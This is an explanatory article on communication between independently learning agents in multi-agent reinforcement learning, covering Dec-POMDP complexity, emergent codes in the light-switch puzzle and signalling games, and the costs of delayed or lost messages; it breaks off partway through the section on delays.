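# Why communication between independently learning agents is costly and unreliable when they act at different times and places

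## Agents that learn separately and what a message could do for them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program or robot that observes, acts and receives rewards, which it uses to improve its behaviour. A team of agents might be the traffic lights at neighbouring junctions or a group of drones searching a valley. Team members could help one another by sending messages about where they are or what they have found. But a message takes time and energy to send, it can arrive late or not at all, and it is useless if the receiver does not know what the sender means by it. Many designers therefore leave messages out. Each agent then learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings, which is called independent learning. How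 much a team loses by not communicating, and when messages are worth the time and energy, depends on the task.

### Two robots that must meet

Suppose two robots have to meet somewhere in an office building so that one can hand the other a parcel. At every step, each robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring room. The team earns a reward of 1 when both are in the same room, and loses a little for every step before that. Each robot sees only the room it is in, which is called partial observation. An empty room looks the same whether the partner is next door or three floors up, so a robot does better if its choice also depends on the rooms it has already searched. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action.

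A common way to learn a policy is Q-learning. The robot keeps a number Q(o, a) for every observation o and action a: its estimate of the reward it will collect in the long run if it takes action a after seeing o. When it has acted, received a reward r and seen the next observation o′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(o′, b) − Q(o, a) ]

The error in brackets is the reward just received plus the value of the best next action b, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new figure, and the discount γ sets how much later rewards count. The robot usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but occasionally tries another at random. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the estimates lead to an optimal policy, but their proof is for a single learner that sees the full state of a world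 with fixed rules.

For the team as a whole the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, build it for m agents from these parts:

- a finite set S of states, here the positions of both robots;
- for each agent i, a set of actions and a set Ωᵢ of possible observations;
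- the probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ) that state s turns into s′ when the agents take actions a₁ to aₘ;
- the probability O(o₁, …, oₘ | a₁, …, aₘ, s′) that the agents then observe o₁ to oₘ;
- a single reward R(s, a₁, …, aₘ) for the whole team.

A local policy πᵢ maps agent i's own history of observations to an action. The task is to find local policies that together maximise the expected sum of rewards over T steps. This model is much harder than its single-agent version, the POMDP, because each agent must act on its own history alone. A lone robot with poor sight can condense everything it has seen into one probability for each state and use those probabilities to plan. Members of a team generally have no such summary, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out. A robot in a team must also consider what its partner may have seen and what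 the partner will do in response.

### When the surroundings learn too

Independent learning hides the partner inside the environment. To see the consequence, let both robots observe the full state for a moment, and write π₂ᵗ(a₂ | s) for the probability that robot 2 takes action a₂ in state s at stage t of its training. Robot 1 then faces these transition probabilities and rewards:

P₁ᵗ(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂ᵗ(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

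R₁ᵗ(s, a₁) = Σ π₂ᵗ(a₂ | s) · R(s, a₁, a₂)

Both sums run over robot 2's actions. P and R are fixed facts about the building, but the weights π₂ᵗ change whenever robot 2 learns something, so the averages P₁ᵗ and R₁ᵗ change too. This is called non-stationarity, and it violates the requirement of fixed rules in Watkins and Dayan's proof.

In a simple version of the meeting problem, two robots each go to either the lobby or the canteen once a day, and both earn 1 if they choose the same place. If robot 2 goes to the lobby on 80% of days, robot 1 learns to value the lobby at 0.8 and the canteen at 0.2. Robot 2 then learns to go to the lobby on only 30% of days, which makes the canteen worth 0.7 to robot 1. But robot 1 keeps going to the lobby because of its old estimates, and its estimate for the lobby falls towards 0.3. This is still above its old estimate of 0.2 for the canteen, so robot 1 will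 try the canteen only through random exploration or after a run of bad luck pushes its lobby estimate below 0.2. By then robot 2 may have changed its behaviour again.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts the known responses to this moving target by sophistication. The simplest algorithms, including plain independent learning, ignore the change. More sophisticated ones forget old experience, prepare replies to particular kinds of partner, learn a model of the partner, or reason about how the partner reasons.

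If robot 2 announces "canteen today" and then goes there, robot 1 no longer needs the average, because it knows a₂ and can use R(s, a₁, a₂), which does not change. This requires a protocol, a shared convention that links what the sender has observed or decided to a signal, and the signal to what the receiver does. If the robots must learn the protocol too, the sender's use of "canteen" also shifts during training, and the pair may never settle on a shared code.

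### Sharing during training

Much current practice compromises by letting agents share information during training. In parameter sharing, all agents use copies of one neural network as their policy. The network is trained on everyone's experience, and each copy acts on its own agent's observations. The broader approach, centralised training with decentralised execution, uses information from all agents during training, after which each agent acts only on its own information. In both cases, the agents' communication happens earlier, during training. Their experience must still be collected in one place, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible for robots that learn while they work.

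Four algorithms recur throughout this field. IQL (independent Q-learning) gives each agent its own Q-learner of the kind described above. In IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation), each agent adjusts its policy directly, in small, bounded steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. MAPPO takes the same bounded steps but, during training, bases them on a value estimate that uses all agents' information. QMIX trains a network that combines the agents' separate Q-values into one value for the team. The network is constrained so that a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's, which lets each agent later pick its own best action without consulting the others.

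Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-Agent Cooperation via Considering Actions of Teammates*, identify that constraint as QMIX's main restriction. In the lobby and canteen example, going to the lobby is better than going to the canteen if the partner is in the lobby, and worse if not. No combination that always rises with each agent's own value can reproduce that pattern. QMIX may still settle on one of the two rooms, but it cannot represent the value of every pair of choices.

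### Messages, traces and distance

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, distinguish communicative actions, which change only what the receivers believe, from domain-level actions, which change the world. Explicit communication uses communicative actions, sent through a dedicated channel such as a radio. Domain-level actions can also carry information, as Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge. A robot that props open the door of every room it has searched shows its partner, hours later, where not to look. Influence through traces in a shared environment is called indirect communication, or stigmergy, a term from the study of social insects. The two robots need no link when one leaves the trace or when the other reads it.

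Agents can be separated in several ways, and each causes a different problem for messages. A message may arrive late. For example, robot 1 may report that it is on the second floor but reach the fourth before the report arrives. Agents may also act in sequence. If robot 1 crosses the building in the morning and robot 2 crosses only in the afternoon, a fast radio does not help them, because robot 1 has finished before robot 2 has anything to report. In an open system, agents or tasks appear and disappear while the system runs, so robot 1 may end up sharing the building with a newcomer trained on a different code. A robot may also be out of range, for instance in the basement. A designer can reduce the effects of delay with time stamps and extend range with relays, but neither gives a newcomer the code that the other agents use.

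### What free messages would buy

Pynadath and Tambe study teams in which all messages arrive instantly and correctly, every agent knows that they have arrived, and sending them carries no penalty. They prove that under these conditions no communication policy beats the simplest one, in which every agent always broadcasts its full observation. Agents who know all the observations can work out what each agent would have said and done under any other policy, including one in which agents keep quiet or lie, and do the same. The team therefore becomes a single decision maker that receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's actions.

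Whether agents can communicate freely affects how hard it is to plan. The formal question is whether, given a complete description of the problem and a horizon of T steps, some set of policies earns a total reward of at least K. Bernstein and colleagues proved this question NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents. Pynadath and Tambe showed that with free communication it is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single agent that can't fully observe its environment.

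PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows as a fixed power of the length of the problem's description, though the computation may still take exponential time. NEXP contains problems whose solutions can be exponentially long, so just writing one down and checking it can take exponential time, and finding one probably takes doubly exponential time. For a description of length 10, exponential time means about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, steps, and doubly exponential time means about 2 to the power 1,024, a number with 309 digits. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. NEXP-complete problems are known to have no fast algorithms, and most theorists believe the same of PSPACE-complete problems, though nobody has proved it.

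The proof by Bernstein and colleagues also shows where the difficulty comes from. They describe a game on a grid whose number of squares is exponential in the length of the game's description. The environment gives each of two agents one square, and each must name a coloured tile to put there. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if the squares are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they are sure to succeed only if both carry the same consistent tiling of the whole grid. If they could tell each other their squares, they would need only two tiles that suit those squares, not a shared plan for the whole grid.

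These are worst-case results, and some teams face an easier problem even without communicating. If the agents' pooled observations determine the state, and no agent's actions affect another's movements or observations, the problem is only NP-complete, according to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011). A computer can then check a proposed plan quickly, although finding one may still be slow. The two meeting robots meet these conditions as long as they cannot block each other's way. Free messages make their problem easier still. By Pynadath and Tambe's result, the problem is then P-complete for teams whose pooled observations determine the state, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time.

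This gain depends on messages carrying no penalty. Once they can carry one, the general problem is NEXP-complete again, because it includes cases where the penalty is too high for messages to be worth sending. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing a box, where time spent communicating is time not spent pushing. A planner must then decide how each robot should act between messages, when it has only its own sensors to rely on.

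### Tan's hunters

The theorems concern planning by someone who already knows the rules of the world, but learners have to discover those rules. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether cooperative agents outperform the same number of independent agents that do not communicate while learning, and what drawbacks cooperation has. The agents were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a small grid. Each hunter saw only a limited field around itself and perceived the relative position of the nearest prey. It earned a reward for a capture and received a small penalty for every other move. All hunters used Q-learning, and Tan let them share sensations, policies or episodes.

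The experiments on shared sensation began with a scout that could not catch prey but reported its moves and what it saw. The hunter used these reports only when it saw no prey itself. It needed fewer steps per capture with a scout, and the advantage grew with the scout's range of vision. Two hunters then scouted for each other. They did better than independent hunters when they could see far enough, but at the shortest range the messages made training worse, because a hunter could not stay with a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

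In Tan's experiments on sharing policies and episodes, each hunter could catch prey alone. In one arrangement, both hunters used and updated a single policy. In another, they averaged their separate policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps. In a third, a hunter that caught prey sent every step of the episode to its partner, which replayed it as if it were its own experience. All three sped up learning, and Tan found no conclusive evidence that any of them was better than the others. Episodes from an expert hunter helped most. Sharing did not change how well the hunters performed in the end.

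The result was different when a capture took two hunters. Independent hunters tended to head straight for the nearest prey, succeeding when both happened to choose the same one and failing otherwise. Neither could tell whether its partner was close by or far off, so their performance kept fluctuating without improving much. Hunters that could see their partner started more slowly but overtook the independent hunters, without sending any messages. Hunters that also exchanged sensations and positions started more slowly still and finished best. Tan's learning curves for this task run to 10,000 trials, compared with 500 for the task that needed only one hunter.

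Tan measured communication by the amount of information sent per step. Scouting requires sending a sensation and an action. When hunters exchange policies, the amount grows with the number of hunters, the size of the policy and the frequency of exchange. Communication can also make learning harder, because once a hunter's perception includes its partners, the number of situations it must learn about can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Only this second burden affected the hunters, since their rewards included no penalty for sending messages. The channel was also instant and reliable, and Tan had fixed the meaning of every message beforehand. The experiments therefore measure how much nearly ideal messages help a learner, and even these sometimes made performance worse.

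Too much sharing can also waste the advantage of having several learners. Nunes and Oliveira note in *On Learning by Exchanging Advice* that agents which share all their episodes amount to a single learning system. They may all follow the same path through the possible solutions instead of exploring different ones. A planner only gains from becoming a single decision maker, but a learner must spread its limited experience over everything the joint decision maker could do.

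Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, measured that burden in a descendant of Tan's task. Two predators chased two prey, and one predator was enough for a capture. Every agent saw all positions, so none had a sighting to report. An independent learner kept values for its own 5 actions in each state, while a central learner kept values for its team's 25 joint actions. This design goes back to *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, in which Claus and Boutilier distinguished learners that ignore their partners from learners that value joint actions. After 200,000 episodes of training, both predators and prey performed worse with central learning, on a 5×5 grid and on an 8×8 grid. Central learning helped in one setting, where the prey were faster, stamina was unlimited and the grid was small. There, predators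 captured prey in 42% less time when both acted on the best joint action than when each averaged over what its partner might do. The larger grid had 11.3 million possible states, and the agents reached only about half of them, most only once or twice. The predators had mostly never tried the best joint action there, and acting on the joint values brought no benefit.

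## Learning a shared code from scratch in the light-switch puzzle

Tan fixed the meaning of the hunters' messages in advance. Without fixed meanings, agents must develop a protocol while they learn. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) used a riddle about prisoners and a light switch to test whether neural networks can do this.

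### The puzzle

A warden keeps several prisoners in separate cells. Every day the warden picks one at random, possibly the same one as the day before, and takes that prisoner to a room with a lamp. The prisoner sees whether the lamp is on, can switch it on or off, and can declare that every prisoner has visited the room. The warden frees all the prisoners if the declaration is true and executes them all if it is false.

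The prisoners can communicate only through the lamp. A prisoner who sets it is back in a cell when the next visitor reads it, and does not know who that visitor will be. In the original riddle, the prisoners can agree on a plan before the first day, but the agents in the experiment had to work out a shared meaning for the lamp by playing the game thousands of times.

Foerster and colleagues gave n prisoners 4n − 6 days, which is six days for three prisoners and ten for four. The team received a reward of 1 for correctly declaring that everyone had visited, −1 for declaring it falsely, and 0 for making no declaration. Prisoners who ignore the lamp can do fairly well by waiting until the last day and then declaring, because by then everyone has visited in 74% of three-prisoner games and 78% of four-prisoner games. Learning a code is therefore worthwhile only if it earns a higher reward than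 this strategy.

For three prisoners, the lamp only needs to show whether one or two different people have visited so far. A prisoner who finds the lamp set to "two" on their first visit must be the third, and can safely declare that everyone has visited. DIAL, one of the two methods described below, found a code of this kind. Such a code is easy to explain but hard to find by search, because each prisoner has so many possible policies. On any day a prisoner is in a cell, in the room with the lamp on, or in the room with the lamp off, which makes 3ᵗ possible histories after t days. After each history, the experiment allows four combinations of lamp setting and declaration. Over ten days, that gives each prisoner 4 to the power 88,572 possible policies.

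### RIAL and DIAL

RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning) treats a message as one more action to learn by trial and error. Each day runs as follows:

1. The agent's network takes in the agent's observation, the lamp's setting, its own previous choices and a memory of earlier days.
2. The network produces one set of Q-values for the actions and another for the messages.
3. The agent uses these values to pick an action and a message.
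4. Training corrects the values of the chosen action and the chosen message, using the Q-learning rule from the previous section.

The sender learns whether a message was good only from the reward the team earns later. If the receiver misreads a sensible message, the sender lowers its estimate of that message's value.

DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) gives the sender more detailed feedback. A neural network learns by gradients: for each of its weights, training works out how a small change would affect the error, then shifts the weight to make the error smaller. DIAL extends this calculation from one agent to another:

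1. During training, the sender's network produces a real number instead of choosing "on" or "off".
2. Training adds random noise to the number and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1.
3. The receiver's network uses this number as an input when it estimates its own Q-values.
4. Training calculates how the receiver's error would change if the number were slightly higher or lower, and passes this gradient back into the sender's network.
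5. After training, the agent turns a positive number into "on" and any other number into "off".

The noise pushes the sender towards extreme values, which survive the rounding in step 5. Foerster and colleagues found it essential for good performance.

The researchers tested RIAL and DIAL, each with parameters shared among the prisoners and with a separate network for each prisoner. With three prisoners, all four combinations learned an optimal policy within 5,000 games and clearly beat agents without a lamp. DIAL with shared parameters learned fastest. With four prisoners, it again did best, while DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL with shared parameters. RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents without a lamp.

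This failure matters most for independent learning, because RIAL with separate networks was the only combination in which each agent learned entirely on its own. DIAL passes gradients between agents, so it is a form of centralised training even when their networks are separate. Separate networks also make the task harder, because any prisoner may follow any other and all four must learn the same convention, whereas a shared network has to learn it only once. After training, neither method helps a newcomer who does not know the code, which is a problem for the firefighting teams discussed later.

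### Why neither agent moves first

A smaller game shows why a code is hard to start. A sender sees one of two equally likely states, 1 or 2, and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses action 1 or 2. Both earn 1 if the action matches the state, and 0 otherwise.

Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, describe the difficulty for both the sender and the receiver. At first the receiver acts at random, so in either state signal A earns the sender an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Signal B earns the same, so the sender has no reason to prefer either one. Because the signals are also random, both states are still equally likely after the receiver hears A. Either action then earns an average of 0.5, and the receiver gains nothing by listening.

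A formula makes the trap precise. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the sender chooses A in state 1 and in state 2, and let q_A and q_B be the probabilities that the receiver chooses action 1 after A and after B. Then the chance of success is

½ + ½ (p₁ − p₂)(q_A − q_B)

If the receiver ignores the signal, q_A equals q_B, the product is zero, and changing p₁ or p₂ makes no difference. Likewise, when p₁ equals p₂, the receiver gains nothing by changing q_A or q_B. The pair escapes only if p₁ comes to differ from p₂ and q_A from q_B.

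Foerster and colleagues found the same obstacle in a game where the correct action depends on one digit the sender sees and another the receiver sees. Until a protocol exists, a RIAL sender's average reward is zero whichever message it sends, so its learned values don't favor any message. A DIAL sender receives a gradient that depends on what the receiver saw and did in each round, and these gradients do not cancel out.

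### Luck, costs and half-finished codes

In practice, agents are rarely exactly at the flat spot, where both signals work equally well. Suppose the sender has an urn for each state, with balls marked for signal A or B, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls marked for action 1 or 2. Each urn starts with one ball of each kind. The players choose by drawing from the relevant urn, and after a success they return each drawn ball and add another of the same kind. If the first round succeeds with state 1, signal A and action 1, the sender now chooses A in state 1 with probability ⅔, and the receiver responds to A with action 1 with probability ⅔. In state 1, A now succeeds with probability ⅔ and B still succeeds with probability ½, so one lucky round has given the sender a reason to prefer A in that state.

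Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) studied this scheme with two states, two signals and two actions in *Learning to signal*. They proved that the urn learners approach perfect coordination in the long run, even though the game has equilibria in which the players communicate badly or not at all. Two independent learners can therefore invent a code without sharing a network, passing gradients or modelling each other. But the proof applies to the limit of endless play, so it doesn't guarantee a code within any given number of rounds.

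The guarantee weakens with more states. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, showed that the expected reward still rises on average and converges, but the agents can settle on an imperfect code. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the sender uses A for both state 1 and state 2, and either B or C for state 3. The receiver is always right about state 3 and right half the time after A, so they succeed ⅔ of the time. If the sender tries B in state 1, the receiver chooses action 3 and both earn nothing, so the sender isn't rewarded for using different signals for states 1 and 2.

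Agents can fail to form a code when signalling and listening reduce their rewards. In *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues deducted reward from the sender for signalling and from the receiver for listening, and let either one opt out. A perfect code would have made up for both deductions, but before a code exists the agents lose reward without gaining anything, so they learn to stop. In simulations of up to 1,000 rounds, the chance of success fell as the deductions grew. Agents that could observe each other's rewards and use them to choose their own policy often agreed on a code even when the deductions were large. Looking further ahead did not always help, since only about half the pairs succeeded when each agent planned around the other's expected response.

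The sender may also be able to earn the team a reward u by acting instead of signalling. If u is 0.3 and there are two states, staying silent and letting the receiver guess earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 on average, while a perfect code earns 1. A partly learned code that succeeds 70% of the time earns only 0.7. For this case, Cope and McBurney prove that a method that keeps the better of two strategies will switch from the best silent strategy to signalling only if the receiver is right more than 80% of the time. This holds even when one optimiser controls both agents, so centralised training does not remove the barrier.

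### Giving the code a push

Designers can reward communication for its own sake until the agents settle on a code. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) adds two terms to the training of independent agents. One encourages the speaker to use all its signals about equally often overall, but to choose more predictably in any particular situation. The other encourages the listener to act differently when it hears a message than it would without one. Neither term favours useful meanings over useless ones, but each makes one agent's behaviour easier for the other to learn from.

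Eccles and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, the speaker saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 signals, and the listener had to add that digit to a second one that only the listener could see. The second task was a treasure hunt in which one agent could find the treasure but never reach it, while its partner could reach it but had to search several tunnels. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which the agents learned to communicate usefully.

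| Added training term | Adding digits | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Speaker only | 98% | 84% |
| Listener only | 88% | 64% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The added terms got communication started in the treasure hunt, but many of the resulting codes were incomplete, as the urn learners' codes can be. In a typical successful run, the first agent reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, and if it wasn't there, its partner had to search the others.

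Cope and McBurney tried a different way to encourage communication, in which the environment emits useful signals before the agents do. Two agents had to stand on the same square to collect a resource, and resources sometimes emitted signals that nearby agents could detect. An agent benefits from learning to respond to such a signal, and its partner can then copy the signal to get the same response. The agents trained with MAPPO and had five signals of their own. When one of these matched a resource signal, they earned an average of 11.9, compared with 9.8 when none did, and results varied much less between runs. When all five matched, the agents began improving earliest but reached only 8.5, probably because they could not tell a partner's signal from a resource's. When only some signals matched, copying rose sharply as performance began to climb, then became less common.

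### A message network that never learns

Learning to act and learning to signal are different jobs, so a designer might give each agent a separate network for messages. Pina, Artaud and De Silva (2024), in *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the obvious way of doing this fails when agents share no parameters. For two agents, let oᵢ be agent i's observation, mᵢ its message, aᵢ its action, θᵢ the weights of its policy network and μᵢ the weights of its message network. The functions g and f stand for the message networks and the policy networks:

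m₁ = g(o₁; μ₁) and m₂ = g(o₂; μ₂)

Q₁ = f(o₁, m₂, a₁; θ₁) and Q₂ = f(o₂, m₁, a₂; θ₂)

Agent 1 learns by reducing its squared error, L₁ = [r + γ max Q₁′ − Q₁]², where Q₁′ is its estimate for the next step. This error depends on θ₁, and on μ₂ through the incoming message m₂. It does not depend on μ₁, the weights of agent 1's own message network, so ∂L₁/∂μ₁ = 0 and agent 1 never changes them. Agent 2's error does depend on μ₁, because agent 2 reads m₁, but agent 2 can update only its own networks. The same argument applies to μ₂, so both message networks keep their initial random weights.

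This problem doesn't appear when the agents share parameters. If both use the same message weights μ, agent 1's error depends on μ through m₂, so training can adjust μ. RIAL also avoids the problem, because it learns a Q-value for each message directly.

Pina and colleagues' remedy is to feed each agent its own message as well:

Q₁ = f(o₁, m₂, m₁, a₁; θ₁)

∂L₁/∂μ₁ = ∂L₁/∂Q₁ · ∂Q₁/∂m₁ · ∂m₁/∂μ₁

This gradient is generally not zero, so the message network can learn. Each agent treats incoming messages as fixed inputs, so agents update only their own networks. The gradient reflects how well m₁ helps agent 1 estimate its own rewards, but it carries no direct information about whether agent 2 understood the message.

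Pina and colleagues tested the remedy on four predators chasing two prey, with a penalty whenever a predator attacked alone. Independent agents without messages never reached a positive total reward, but those with the remedy did. Larger policy networks could not replace messages in this task. In a StarCraft battle, messages made almost no difference, whether or not the agents shared parameters, and larger policy networks helped more. They conclude that messages in such a task only add overhead, because the agents must train and run an extra network.

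An untrained message network may still be useful. Its output is an arbitrary but fixed function of what the sender sees, so a receiver may be able to learn it. Lőrincz and colleagues make the related point that an agent that has stopped learning can teach one that is still learning. Pina and colleagues do not include untrained message networks in the four set-ups they compare, so it is unclear how much of the gain in the predator result came from training the networks.

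MARL-CPC gives the message network a goal that does not involve reward at all. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train each agent to reconstruct its own observation xᵢ from the combined messages m of all agents. Agent i maximises

log P(xᵢ | m) − KL( Q(mᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ P(mᵢ) )

P(xᵢ | m) is the probability that the agent's decoder gives to its actual observation. Q(mᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the agent chooses message mᵢ after that observation. The KL term penalises Q for straying far from P, a fixed distribution in which all messages are equally likely. Each agent can adjust its own weights towards this goal without seeing the other agents' weights. The separate reinforcement learner then uses the messages to choose actions.

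Yoshida and Taniguchi tested this in tasks where the sender had nothing to gain. In the first, two agents each had to choose left or right, and only one of them knew the correct answer. Each earned 1 for a correct choice and lost 0.1 for a wrong one. Without communication, the uninformed agent averages 0.45, so the pair earns at most 1.45. Agents that treated messages as actions stayed at that level, while MARL-CPC came close to the maximum of 2. In the second task, a stationary agent that earned nothing could see where rewards were buried on a 4×4 grid, and MARL-CPC helped that agent's partner dig them up. When the two agents in the left-or-right task were rewarded only if both were correct, agents that treated messages as actions also learned to communicate, but more slowly and less reliably than MARL-CPC.

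These results weaken the case against communication between independent learners, including those with separate rewards. Separate rewards can otherwise lead agents to stop communicating, as some teams of language models do. But both tasks had only two agents and more signals than facts to report. With a one-bit lamp, an agent must leave most of its information out of its message, and reconstructing its own observation may not teach it which part the receiver needs.

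### When old messages mislead

Deep Q-learning usually relies on experience replay, which stores past experience and trains the network on random samples of it. This makes better use of each game and keeps the network from fitting only its most recent experience. When several agents learn at once, the stored games were played with partners whose policies have since changed, so Foerster and colleagues turned replay off for RIAL.

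Suppose the receiver in the two-state game stores a round in which the sender saw state 1 and sent A, the receiver chose action 1, and both earned a reward of 1. The sender then changes its code to use B for state 1 and A for state 2. When the receiver trains on the old round, it learns to answer A with action 1, which is now wrong.

Switching replay off can also hurt performance. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that independent StarCraft agents, which sent no messages, did worse without replay than with ordinary replay, even though the replayed records were outdated. Labelling each record with the training iteration and the rate of random exploration at the time worked best, because it let an agent tell early experience from late. The labels helped most when the networks had no memory of earlier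 steps.

*Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2020) updates the stored messages instead. For each stored round, the method runs the sender's current policy on what the sender saw at the time and replaces the old message with the new output. In the example, A becomes B, and the receiver learns the correct response to B, which is action 1. Replacing messages works because a message changes only what the receiver observes. Rewriting a physical action would be harder, since a different action might have led to a different state and reward.

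In one test of the idea, a speaker had to guide a listener to one of five coloured landmarks. Agents trained without the correction reliably reached only about four of them. With the correction, agents reached all five more often, and many runs improved suddenly, perhaps because the listener could take up a better code before the speaker abandoned it. Labelling records with the training iteration did not help here. The correction still helped when a quarter of the messages went missing, as long as the relabelled data lost messages at the same rate.

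Correcting messages takes more care in a chain, because a sender's message may depend on one it received. In another task, three speakers each knew one wrong colour and passed this information along a line to a listener. Updating each message once gave no significant improvement. Updating them in order, starting with the first speaker, led to much faster learning and better final performance. In the light-switch puzzle, every lamp setting can depend on the one before, so an exact correction would have to start on the first day of each game.

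Relabelling requires the sender's observations and current policy. A simulator can supply these during centralised training, but robots that learn separately in the field would have to send them to each other, which takes more communication than sending the messages they are trying to learn.

### Testing whether messages matter

Signals can look meaningful even if nobody uses them. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues trained two agents to play games together. Each round, both agents saw a new table of payoffs, exchanged signals and then acted. The signals came to predict the sender's next action, as if the agents had learned a code for announcing their plans. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every signal with a random one before it arrived. The sender's original signals still predicted its actions just as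 well, although the other agent never received them.

The pattern arose because the network used the same internal layers to produce both the action and the signal, so situations that led to different actions tended to produce different signals too. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for the two, the link between signal and action almost vanished.

Researchers distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. To measure listening, they hold the situation fixed, give the receiver each possible message in turn, and compare its action probabilities. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of cases in the smallest games, which had two actions per agent, and in 99.9% of cases in games with eight actions per agent.

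If agents trained with a channel earn more reward than agents trained without one, they are probably using the channel. Cutting the channel after training is a weaker test, because neural networks often perform badly on unfamiliar inputs, and performance may fall even if the messages carried nothing useful. Yoshida and Taniguchi replaced messages with zeros or random values and saw performance drop, but their comparison with agents that never had a channel is stronger evidence.

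Eccles and colleagues tested whether the second agent in the treasure hunt responded to messages by replacing them with a constant signal, the one most closely linked to one tunnel. In a typical run, the agent reached that tunnel in an average of 36 steps, compared with 101 when the messages were left unchanged. A similar test for the prisoners would flip the lamp between two visits, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the next visitor makes a different declaration.

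## Cooperative navigation when messages arrive late or are lost

A moving robot's report of its position may be out of date by the time it arrives. The lamp in the prisoners' puzzle avoids this problem because the number of visitors cannot change between one visit and the next. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies delayed messages in a navigation task. Eight agents and eight landmarks start at random positions on a plane. At each of 60 steps, an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. The team's goal is to cover as many landmarks as possible while avoiding collisions. Each agent sees its three nearest landmarks but none of its teammates, so two agents may head for the same landmark without knowing it. They can warn each other, but messages take one to five steps to arrive.

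### How a report loses its value

Suppose exactly one of two landmarks is free, and which one it is switches with probability 0.1 at each step. A teammate reports the free landmark, and the report arrives d steps later. Let p_d be the probability that it is still right. After one more step, the report is right if it was right and no switch occurred, or if it was wrong and a switch occurred:

p_{d+1} = 0.9 p_d + 0.1 (1 − p_d)

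A fresh report is right, so p₀ = 1, and the solution is p_d = (1 + 0.8^d)/2. The probability that the report is still right falls to 0.90 after one step, 0.66 after five and 0.55 after ten.

An agent receives a reward of 1 for going to the free landmark, and a guess is right half the time. If sending a message reduces the reward by 0.1, it is worth sending only while p_d, the probability that a message delayed by d steps is still correct, exceeds 0.6. This holds for delays of up to seven steps. Before the 0.1 is subtracted, a message raises the expected reward by 0.105 at a delay of seven steps and by 0.084 at eight.

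A late message can do harm when the agent has a better option than following it, even though a very old report is still slightly better than a guess here. Suppose a third landmark always earns 0.7. The agent should then follow reports up to four steps old and otherwise choose the third landmark. If it has learned from fresh reports and trusts them all, a report ten steps old earns it 0.55 on average, less than the 0.7 it would earn without any message. *CoDe* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in StarCraft battles, where algorithms designed for prompt messages could do worse with late messages than with none.

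### Messages in transit

In Gao and colleagues' model, the environment draws a separate random delay for each link at each step. A message that agent j sends to agent i at step t with delay d arrives at step t + d. A message can therefore arrive before one sent earlier, and if several from the same sender arrive together, the receiver keeps only the newest. The agents do not observe the delays.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume the Markov property, that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) explains that delays break this assumption. For example, if a warning sent at step 17 arrives at step 21 and makes its receiver change course, the agents' positions at step 20 are not enough to predict that change.

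Gao and colleagues restore the property by adding a message buffer Bₜ to the state. The buffer holds the messages that have arrived and those still in transit. Write s̃ₜ = (sₜ, Bₜ) for the enlarged state, and uₜ for all the actions and outgoing messages at step t. Then

P(s̃ₜ₊₁ | s̃₀, …, s̃ₜ, u₀, …, uₜ) = P(s̃ₜ₊₁ | s̃ₜ, uₜ)

This holds because the next buffer depends only on the current buffer, the new messages and their delays. The delays may follow their own pattern, such as a spell of congestion, but the model includes that pattern in sₜ.

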